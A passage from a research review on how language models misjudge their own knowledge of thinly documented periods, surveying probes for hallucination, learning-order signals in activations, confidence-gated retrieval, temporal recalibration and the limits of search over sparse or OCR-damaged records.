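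| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Token probability was no better than chance at catching associated hallucinations, which fits Ni and colleagues' results for films and songs.

Training a model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. When it was trained to refuse associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to them.

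Both models are small by current standards, and they only had to complete short factual sentences. Cheang and colleagues didn't test the models' stated confidence. A model that reasons before answering might recall Obama's birth in Hawaii and correct itself.

### When the model learned something

Activations also carry some information about when in training a model learned about a subject. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, training it further on a smaller set of text about six groups of historical figures, one group after another. They replaced every name with a made-up alias so the model couldn't recognise anyone from pretraining.

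They then asked the model about the aliases and averaged its activations for each group. The six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order the model had learned the groups. A probe distinguished members of the first group from those of the sixth with about 90% accuracy, even for people it hadn't been trained on. Accuracy was about 80% with more natural aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse", and lower for groups learned close together.

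In a version with two groups, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model itself to identify which stage an alias came from. It was right 79.8% of the time on aliases left out of that training, compared with 50% for guessing. The model can therefore access this information, but they don't claim that it does so without the extra training. Differences in confidence don't fully explain the result, since the probe still worked at most token positions after they matched the groups on measures such as the spread of the output probabilities.

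This is the order of learning, which may be unrelated to the order of events. If a model learned about Cleopatra in the sixth stage and about a modern politician in the first, Cleopatra would appear more recent by this signal. Pretraining usually mixes documents of different ages, so the two orders should mostly be unrelated there. They could coincide if a developer kept updating a model with newer text, as Pęzik and colleagues suspected had happened with Claude Sonnet 4. Even then, some of the new text would be about old events. A recent biography of Cleopatra, for example, would make her look recently learned.

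The signal also mixes recency with quantity. Training on one group for 15 passes instead of 5 moved it further towards the "recent" end of the line, and returning to an earlier group at the end of training moved that group to the recent end. A direction that separated groups the model had seen from those it hadn't also put the seen groups in training order, so familiarity and recency overlap in the activations. A further 30 passes over all six groups mixed together reduced the probe's accuracy from over 90% to about 63%. If a developer did train on text in date order, the people and places of the last month before the cutoff might look more familiar than their few documents justify, because the model had learned about them most recently. Nobody has tested this in pretraining.

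### Famous names and thinly covered events

A familiarity signal could work for an obscure name from a period the model has read little about. If a model has read almost nothing about a minor eleventh-century prince with an unusual name, any wrong answer about him will probably be an unassociated hallucination, which a probe can often detect. If the model also learned to refuse when the signal indicated low familiarity, it would be cautious about such princes without knowing that it had read little about the period.

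The signal could easily fail when a famous person is involved in a thinly covered event. Suppose someone asks which town Emmanuel Macron visited on 17 June 2026, and only a few local reports mention the visit. The model has learned a great deal about Macron, so if it doesn't recall the visit, it may name Amiens, his birthplace, and its activations would look much as they do when it recalls a fact correctly. The earlier example of a mayor elected just before the cutoff has the same problem.

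It also matters where researchers read the signal, because in these models the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "Which town did Macron visit on 17 June 2026?", the activations at "Macron" are the same whatever date follows, so Ferrando and colleagues' latents, which are read at the name, couldn't respond to the date. A probe at the end of the question could, but Cheang and colleagues' probe at that position still did poorly on associated hallucinations.

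Familiarity with a subject is also weak evidence that a particular question about it has a known answer. A model may recognise Alodia's name because modern historians have written about the kingdom, but fail to detect that its ruler in 1050 is unknown.

### Signals sorted by date

No published study seems to have measured whether familiarity signals weaken for periods that models know little about. The closest test is by Ferrando and colleagues, who used 283 songs released after the models' cutoffs. The unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known-entity latent was active on 6%, 22% and 13%. The unknown-entity latent was therefore active more often in all three models, but it missed about a quarter to a half of the songs. Without a comparison by release date, the result also can't show whether familiarity declines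 over the last months before a cutoff.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, sorted an internal signal by year, but it measures whether a fact has changed since the model's cutoff rather than the model's familiarity with a subject. They trained probes to predict this for facts such as who coaches a football club. Questions about later years more often concern changed facts, so a probe could score well just by detecting the year. To prevent this, they tested only questions about years after the cutoff. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 across six models, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for existing methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency. The probe's direction was also nearly perpendicular to those for correctness and uncertainty.

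The training text could hardly have reported changes that happened after it ended, so the probe must rely mainly on earlier clues, perhaps how often a post changes hands or how long its holder has served. If only 20% of the answers could be checked, using the probe to choose which ones would have caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for a simple estimate based on how often facts change.

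Elbadry and colleagues plotted the average score by year for four models. It was low for facts that had last changed long before the cutoff and rose for changes near and after it. The rise near the cutoff would be expected if the models had read little about the newest office-holders. But it could also occur because jobs that changed hands recently tend to change hands again soon. Counting the relevant training text would distinguish these explanations, but Elbadry and colleagues didn't do this.

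## Retrieval and other ways to correct misplaced confidence

An assistant with a search tool can look up who won a mayoral election in June 2026 instead of relying on memory. But many systems search only when the model seems unsure, so a model that is overconfident about a period it knows little about may never look up the facts it lacks.

### How much a search helps

Search helps a lot when a web page states the answer. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested five commercial models on 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about common knowledge and half were about details of news stories from 17 and 18 November 2025, probably after the models' training data ended. On the news questions, search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 37% to 83% and Grok 4 Fast's from 24% to 83%, with refusals counted as wrong.

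The benefit is less clear when the model has to forecast. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) introduced Daily Oracle, a benchmark that turns each day's news into questions about what will happen. Paleka and colleagues found that the wording of the questions gave away some answers. The published results cover 31,510 questions from 2020 to 2024 and models that are now old. Without retrieved documents, average accuracy fell smoothly over the five years, from 65% to 51% on yes-or-no questions and from 58% to 52% on multiple-choice ones. The decline began before some models' cutoffs. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a cutoff of April 2024, scored 78% on multiple-choice questions about 2021, 69% on 2023 and 62% on 2024.

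Dai and colleagues then gave models the five most relevant articles from before each event. Recent articles generally raised accuracy, but accuracy still declined for later events. The decline is understandable because the articles stopped the day before the outcome. A model could remember the outcome of an event in 2020 from its training data, but usually not that of an event in late 2024.

A better test gave each model the article that the question came from. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but most models still did somewhat worse on later articles. Dai and colleagues think the models' internal representations had gone out of date. Memory could also explain the decline, since a model that misreads an article about 2020 may still answer correctly from what it learned in training.

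Documents also made Mixtral 8x7B refuse fewer questions. It refused 14–28% when given no documents, 3–15% when given retrieved articles and at most 4.2% when given the source article. Answering more often is an improvement only if the documents contain the answer.

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, tested ten newer models on 150 questions from Kalshi, the betting exchange that Nel used. All the questions resolved after the models' cutoffs. Each model made forecasts at five points between the opening and closing of betting, with and without a search tool that returned only pages from before that point. The score compares the model's Brier score with that of the market price:

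$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{BS}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{BS}_{\text{market}}}$$

A model that matches the market scores 0. Search improved every model's overall score, but the effect varied by subject.

| Subject | Models that search helped | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | 10 of 10 | +0.96 |
| Sports | 10 of 10 | +0.39 |
| Financial markets | 5 of 10 | +0.07 |
| Science and technology | 4 of 10 | −0.03 |
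| Politics | 3 of 10 | −0.08 |

On politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search (−0.005) and fell far behind with it (−0.484). Lee and colleagues suggest that public web pages lack much of the information that matters for some subjects. But they used only 30 questions per subject and report no confidence intervals, so the small negative averages could be chance. The sizes of search's effects are also hard to compare across subjects. If search lowers a model's Brier score by 0.05, its skill score rises by 0.5 where the market's Brier score is 0.10 but by only 0.25 where it is 0.20.

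### When a search is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is right without a search, and $q$ the probability that it is right after one. Let $c$ be the cost of searching in time and money, expressed as the gain in accuracy that would just justify it. The model should search when

$$q - p > c$$

The model has no access to $p$, so it has to use its confidence instead. Suppose its search rule assumes that a search leads to a right answer 90% of the time, and that searching is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy by more than 10 points. The model will then search whenever its confidence is below 80%. The table applies this rule to the three questions from the start of the report, with invented figures for many questions of each kind.

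| Question | Confidence | Accuracy without search | Accuracy after search | Decision | Gain from searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 1998 World Cup | 99% | 99% | 99% | No search | 0 |
| Small-town mayor elected in June 2026 | 85% | 40% | 90% | No search | 50 points |
| Ruler of Alodia in 1050 | 60% | 0% | 0% | Search | 0 |

The model skips the search on the mayoral question, the only one that would have helped, because it estimates a gain of 5 points when the actual gain would be 50. On the Alodia question, it is less confident and does search, but no source names the ruler. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a model skips a search because its confidence of 75% exceeds a threshold of 70%, although answers given with that confidence are right only half the time.

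Lowering all confidence by 10 points would make the model search for the mayor. But it would also make the model search on well-covered questions that it answers with 85% confidence and gets right 85% of the time. Searching on those questions gains only 5 points, and a search has to gain more than 10 to be worthwhile. The correction therefore has to be larger for the thinly covered period than for the others.

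### What makes commercial models search

Some models search at roughly the right times, at least for recent news. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. On 90 of the other 152 it chose "not enough information", so it often seemed to detect that it lacked the fact but still didn't search. However, its prompt limited searches to current information or obscure facts it didn't know. Grok 4 Fast received the same instruction, but GPT-5 mini didn't because of a fault in the test.

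Wording explains part of this success. About 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", but only one common-knowledge question did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model by the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus roughly the share on which it failed to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83–0.85 on questions with such a cue and 0.57–0.58 on those without, so they still searched on many questions with no cue. But the common-knowledge questions were so easy that all five models got at least 98% right without search, so a model could tell the two sets apart without fine judgements about its own knowledge.

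Cues of this kind won't trigger a search about the eleventh century. Stating the current date in the prompt doesn't help either, since it doesn't show which older periods the model knows little about. Developers' instructions can in principle cover such questions. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a system prompt, extracted from a GPT-4.1 model, that instructs the model to search for information that can change and for obscure or highly specific facts. A question about Alodia falls under the instruction on obscure facts, but the model has to judge what counts as obscure.

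### Can confidence pick the right questions?

In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) tested whether a model's confidence is a good guide to when it should search. They used two Qwen3 models and about 2,000 questions from each of three standard question sets. Each model first answered without documents, and they measured its confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If confidence was low, the system fetched one or five passages and the model answered again. They compared this with simple policies that ignored confidence but had the same limit on the average number of passages.

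When the limit was half a passage per question, using confidence raised accuracy in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. With more passages available, the benefit depended on how often passages did harm. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of questions on which passages turn a wrong answer into a right one, and $\rho^-$ the share on which they turn a right answer into a wrong one. If accuracy without passages is $a_0$, then always retrieving gives $a_0 + \rho^+ - \rho^-$, while a perfect choice for each question gives $a_0 + \rho^+$. The most that choosing can add to the better of the two fixed policies is therefore

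$$\min(\rho^+, \rho^-)$$

The table shows three settings that use the same trivia questions. In the first row, each question came with a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer. In the other two rows, the system had to search 3.5 million Wikipedia passages.

| Model and source | Accuracy with no passages → five | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Most that choosing can add | Gain from using confidence |
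|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, small pools | 54.1% → 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% | 3.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Qwen3 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1% → 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% | 13.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2% → 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% | 9.2 points | 1.0 point |

The last column is for a limit of two passages per question. Confidence predicted moderately well whether the first passage would fix an answer or spoil it (AUROC 0.63 to 0.74), but it was close to useless for deciding between one passage and five. The method also takes extra time because the model must answer every question once without documents, which takes nearly as long as answering with one passage. When Dong and colleagues counted that time, only three of the seven settings still showed a gain.

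They didn't sort the questions by period. For a period that a model knows little about, retrieval should have many errors to fix and few right answers to spoil, so it would usually be worthwhile if the documents exist. But confidence may be a worse guide to when to search for those periods. On Kale's local news questions in Marathi, the confidence that models stated before answering barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so a system that relied on it would choose when to search almost at random.

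Chhikara tested whether better calibration would improve decisions about when to answer and when to retrieve again. He gave three models questions that require combining several facts, and recorded each model's answer and stated confidence before retrieval and after each of three rounds. He then replayed these records twice. Both times, the system answered once confidence reached 70%, retrieved again if it was lower, and gave no answer if it was still below 70% after three rounds. One replay used the stated confidence, and the other used confidence recalibrated on separate questions by a method that rescales the scores but never reverses the ranking of two answers.

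| Model and question set | Accuracy of answers given | Questions answered | Right answers, share of all questions | Average retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 42% → 83% | 100% → 56% | 42% → 46% | 0.07 → 2.44 |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 16% → 46% | 100% → 7% | 16% → 3% | 0.26 → 2.92 |
| Qwen3 235B, HotpotQA | 61% → 80% | 100% → 95% | 61% → 76% | 0.42 → 1.40 |
| Qwen3 235B, MuSiQue | 44% → 60% | 95% → 65% | 42% → 39% | 1.10 → 2.14 |

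Recalibration raised the accuracy of the answers the system gave by 16 to 41 points across all six combinations of model and question set. This helps users who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. But the system answered fewer questions, and on MuSiQue it got fewer right overall. Always retrieving three times gave the most correct answers in every case, but the passages included ones that the datasets mark as containing the evidence, so retrieval would do worse with a real search engine.

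An additional retrieval fixed a wrong answer 17.7% of the time and spoiled a right one 3.6% of the time. These averages don't show which questions will benefit. Confidence is an estimate of $p$, the chance that the current answer is right, but deciding whether to retrieve also requires an estimate of $q$, the chance that the answer will be right after retrieval. For the Alodia question, $p$ and $q$ are equally low.

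Recalibration worked for Chhikara partly because he kept the threshold at 70%. It changed none of the decisions that Dong and colleagues checked, because they set their thresholds from data and recalibration left the questions in the same order. Neither method would prioritize the mayoral question over a well-covered question with the same stated confidence. That would require information about the period or subject, such as an estimate of how much text covers it.

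### Finding passages from the right year

Even when a system searches, it can retrieve a passage about the wrong year. Most retrieval systems rank passages by how close they are in meaning to the question, and "Who was chief executive in 2016?" is close in meaning to a sentence about the chief executive in 2021.

*Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar, 2026) presents TempoRAG, a system built to deal with this. It classifies each question as current, historical or timeless. For historical questions, it keeps passages dated near the time the question is about, with a narrow window for an exact date and a wide one for a decade. In November 2026, the researchers compared it with ordinary ranking by meaning and with a fixed filter that keeps passages within two years of the date.

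| Questions | Ranking by meaning | Fixed two-year filter | TempoRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 generated questions, mostly on office-holders, winners and the like | 64.9% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| 193 similar questions on six selected subjects | 33.2% | 68.4% | 76.2% |
| 500 questions on Wikipedia pages | 26.0% | 27.0% | 29.6% |

The first two rows give the share of exact answers. The last row gives the share of cases in which the selected sentence overlapped with the right answer, which is a much easier standard. In that row's test, fewer than 1% of TempoRAG's answers were exact.

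Filtering by date accounted for most of the improvement on the generated questions. Replacing TempoRAG's flexible window with the fixed one changed no scores there. TempoRAG's lead over the fixed filter on the 193 questions probably comes from how it ranks the remaining passages. Filtering by date helped much less on the Wikipedia pages. Each passage's stored date was the first one in its text, often someone's year of birth, so the filter could discard the paragraph that held the answer.

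TempoRAG offers little evidence about when a model should trust its memory. Its system extracts answers from passages without a language model, so it has no memory to trust, and searching on every question gave the same scores as letting the system decide when to search. Still, skipping a needed search can hurt accuracy. When one failed version wrongly classified 16 of the 77 questions as needing no search, the share of exact answers fell from 94.8% to 74.0%.

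A later version did not reliably distinguish the present from the recent past. Agarwal and colleagues had used a small language model to label its training questions. For each year from 2015 to 2021, that model had labelled between 17% and 63% of the questions naming that year as being about the present. They added a rule that classified questions naming 2024 or an earlier year as historical, and the system then matched the original scores.

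### Lowering confidence without a search

Two older methods are meant to correct confidence within the model itself. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained T5, a small model by current standards, on news articles from 2010 to 2018, with the publication year in front of each text, as in "year: 2014". They used the same number of articles from each year because they expected a model to forget facts from years with less text.

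The year markers slightly improved recall of facts that change over time. Word overlap with the right answer, scored from 0 to 100, rose from 28.1 to 29.6 for 2010–2018 and from 19.8 to 22.2 for 2019–2020. For a question about who led the British government in 2011, the model trained without markers output Theresa May, while the one trained with them output the correct answer, David Cameron.

The markers also affected confidence about the future. As Dhingra and colleagues moved the year in the question from 2019 towards 2029, the model became less confident in its 2018 answers, and its confidence fell fastest for facts that had changed before. On a separate set of 86 handwritten questions, the model was on average more uncertain about things that change often, such as the location of an awards show, than about things that never change, such as the location of a landmark. This is sensible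 behaviour, but it tracks how often facts change rather than how much relevant text the model was trained on. The marker also gives the date of writing, so a 2018 article on medieval Nubia would count as text from 2018. In a more recent, related method, van Adrichem and colleagues post-trained a model with years in its prompts, which changed the year it stated but barely changed its use of tense.

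Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, left the question-answering model alone and adjusted its confidence afterwards. A second model estimated how long a fact of that kind usually stays true. If $c$ is the original confidence, $m$ the time since the training data ended and $d$ the duration of the fact, the new confidence is

$$c_m = c \cdot \Pr(d \ge m)$$

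Suppose a model is 80% confident about who coaches a football club, its data ended three years ago, and a coach has a 25% chance of lasting that long. Multiplying the two percentages lowers its confidence to 20%.

Zhang and Choi tested this on 322 questions whose answers can change, scoring systems from 2018 against the correct answers for 2021. One system, DPR, looked up passages in a copy of Wikipedia, and they compared the discount with giving DPR a newer copy.

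| DPR system | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 Wikipedia | 17.1% | 0.433 |
| 2018 Wikipedia, all confidence lowered by the same amount | 17.1% | 0.259 |
| 2018 Wikipedia, confidence discounted by duration | 17.1% | 0.235 |
| 2021 Wikipedia | 19.6% | 0.370 |

The discount improved calibration much more than the newer documents did, but only the newer documents improved accuracy. When Zhang and Choi instead lowered confidence equally for all answers, by the same total, they still got nearly nine-tenths of the improvement in calibration. Knowing which facts change quickly therefore added little for this system, though it added more for a system that answered from memory.

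They also used the estimated duration to decide when to search. The system searched if the fact had at least a 50% chance of having changed and otherwise answered from memory. It searched on 46% of the questions and got 20.5% right overall, compared with 17.4% for never searching and 19.6% for always searching. The lead over always searching was about three questions. GPT-4, which could decline to answer, declined most questions whether or not their answers had changed (95% of those that had and 79% of those that hadn't).

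This correction doesn't help with periods before the cutoff that have little training text. In the last month of the training data, $m$ is close to zero, so the formula barely changes confidence, even though recent text is thinnest there. The formula also doesn't correct confidence about the name of a ruler in 1050, because that fact doesn't change, regardless of how much the model knows about it.

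Later work has used other methods to estimate whether information is still valid. *Chronocept* (2025) represents the validity of a piece of information over time as a continuous curve, which can be lopsided, whereas Zhang and Choi's best system chose among 13 fixed durations. Elbadry and colleagues used a probe to estimate the risk of change from a model's activations. A second probe distinguished wrong answers that named a former holder of a post from those that named someone with no recorded connection to it, with an average AUROC of 0.96 on changed facts. This distinction could be useful for periods a model knows little about, because naming an unconnected person suggests that the model never learned the fact, while naming a former office-holder suggests that it needs newer information.

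### What a search can't find

A search can only return what someone has recorded, digitised and indexed. Agarwal and colleagues' collection had no passage on who was president of Brazil in 2016, and every system that used only passages from that year got the question wrong. Adding a page would fill that gap, but for many older periods the missing record is on paper in an archive or no longer exists.

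Digitised records often contain errors too. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns scanned pages into text, often misreads faded ink and old type. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) tests language models on questions about historical texts containing these errors, and shows that even a small error can lead to a wrong answer.

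These errors do the most damage where records are few. If OCR misreads 5% of letters at random, it transcribes a ten-letter name correctly with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. A keyword search would then have a 40% chance of missing a person mentioned in only one document. For someone with five mentions, the chance of missing every mention is $0.40^5$, or about 1%.

*Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to correct OCR errors and then searches the archive by meaning. A model might wrongly replace a rare name with a familiar one, such as changing the invented name Varnia to Varna, a city in Bulgaria. The system can also search the uncorrected text, which would limit the effect of such mistakes.

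Giving a model an accurate historical text doesn't guarantee a good answer. In Creanga and Dinu's test on German weather records, retrieval couldn't have removed the drift in the models' ratings between centuries, because their input already included the relevant passages.

Search can also reproduce the imbalance in the training text. In the earlier example, 4,000 documents named the old mayor and 40 named the new one. If a search engine ignored dates and returned five of them at random, the chance of getting even one that named the new mayor would be

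$$1 - \left(\frac{4000}{4040}\right)^5 \approx 0.05$$

Real search engines usually favour recent pages, which helps with questions about the current mayor. This could hurt with older history, because a search about 1950s local politics may return pages about the present council.

Searching can be worse than not searching when no source has the answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that would have declined to answer without search may attempt an answer after finding loosely related pages. If the question is about a ruler of Alodia, those pages might name a king of Makuria, the better-documented Nubian kingdom to the north. The most useful result would be a historian's statement that no surviving source names the ruler, because it would justify answering that nobody knows. An empty search doesn't show whether the record is lost or merely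 not online.
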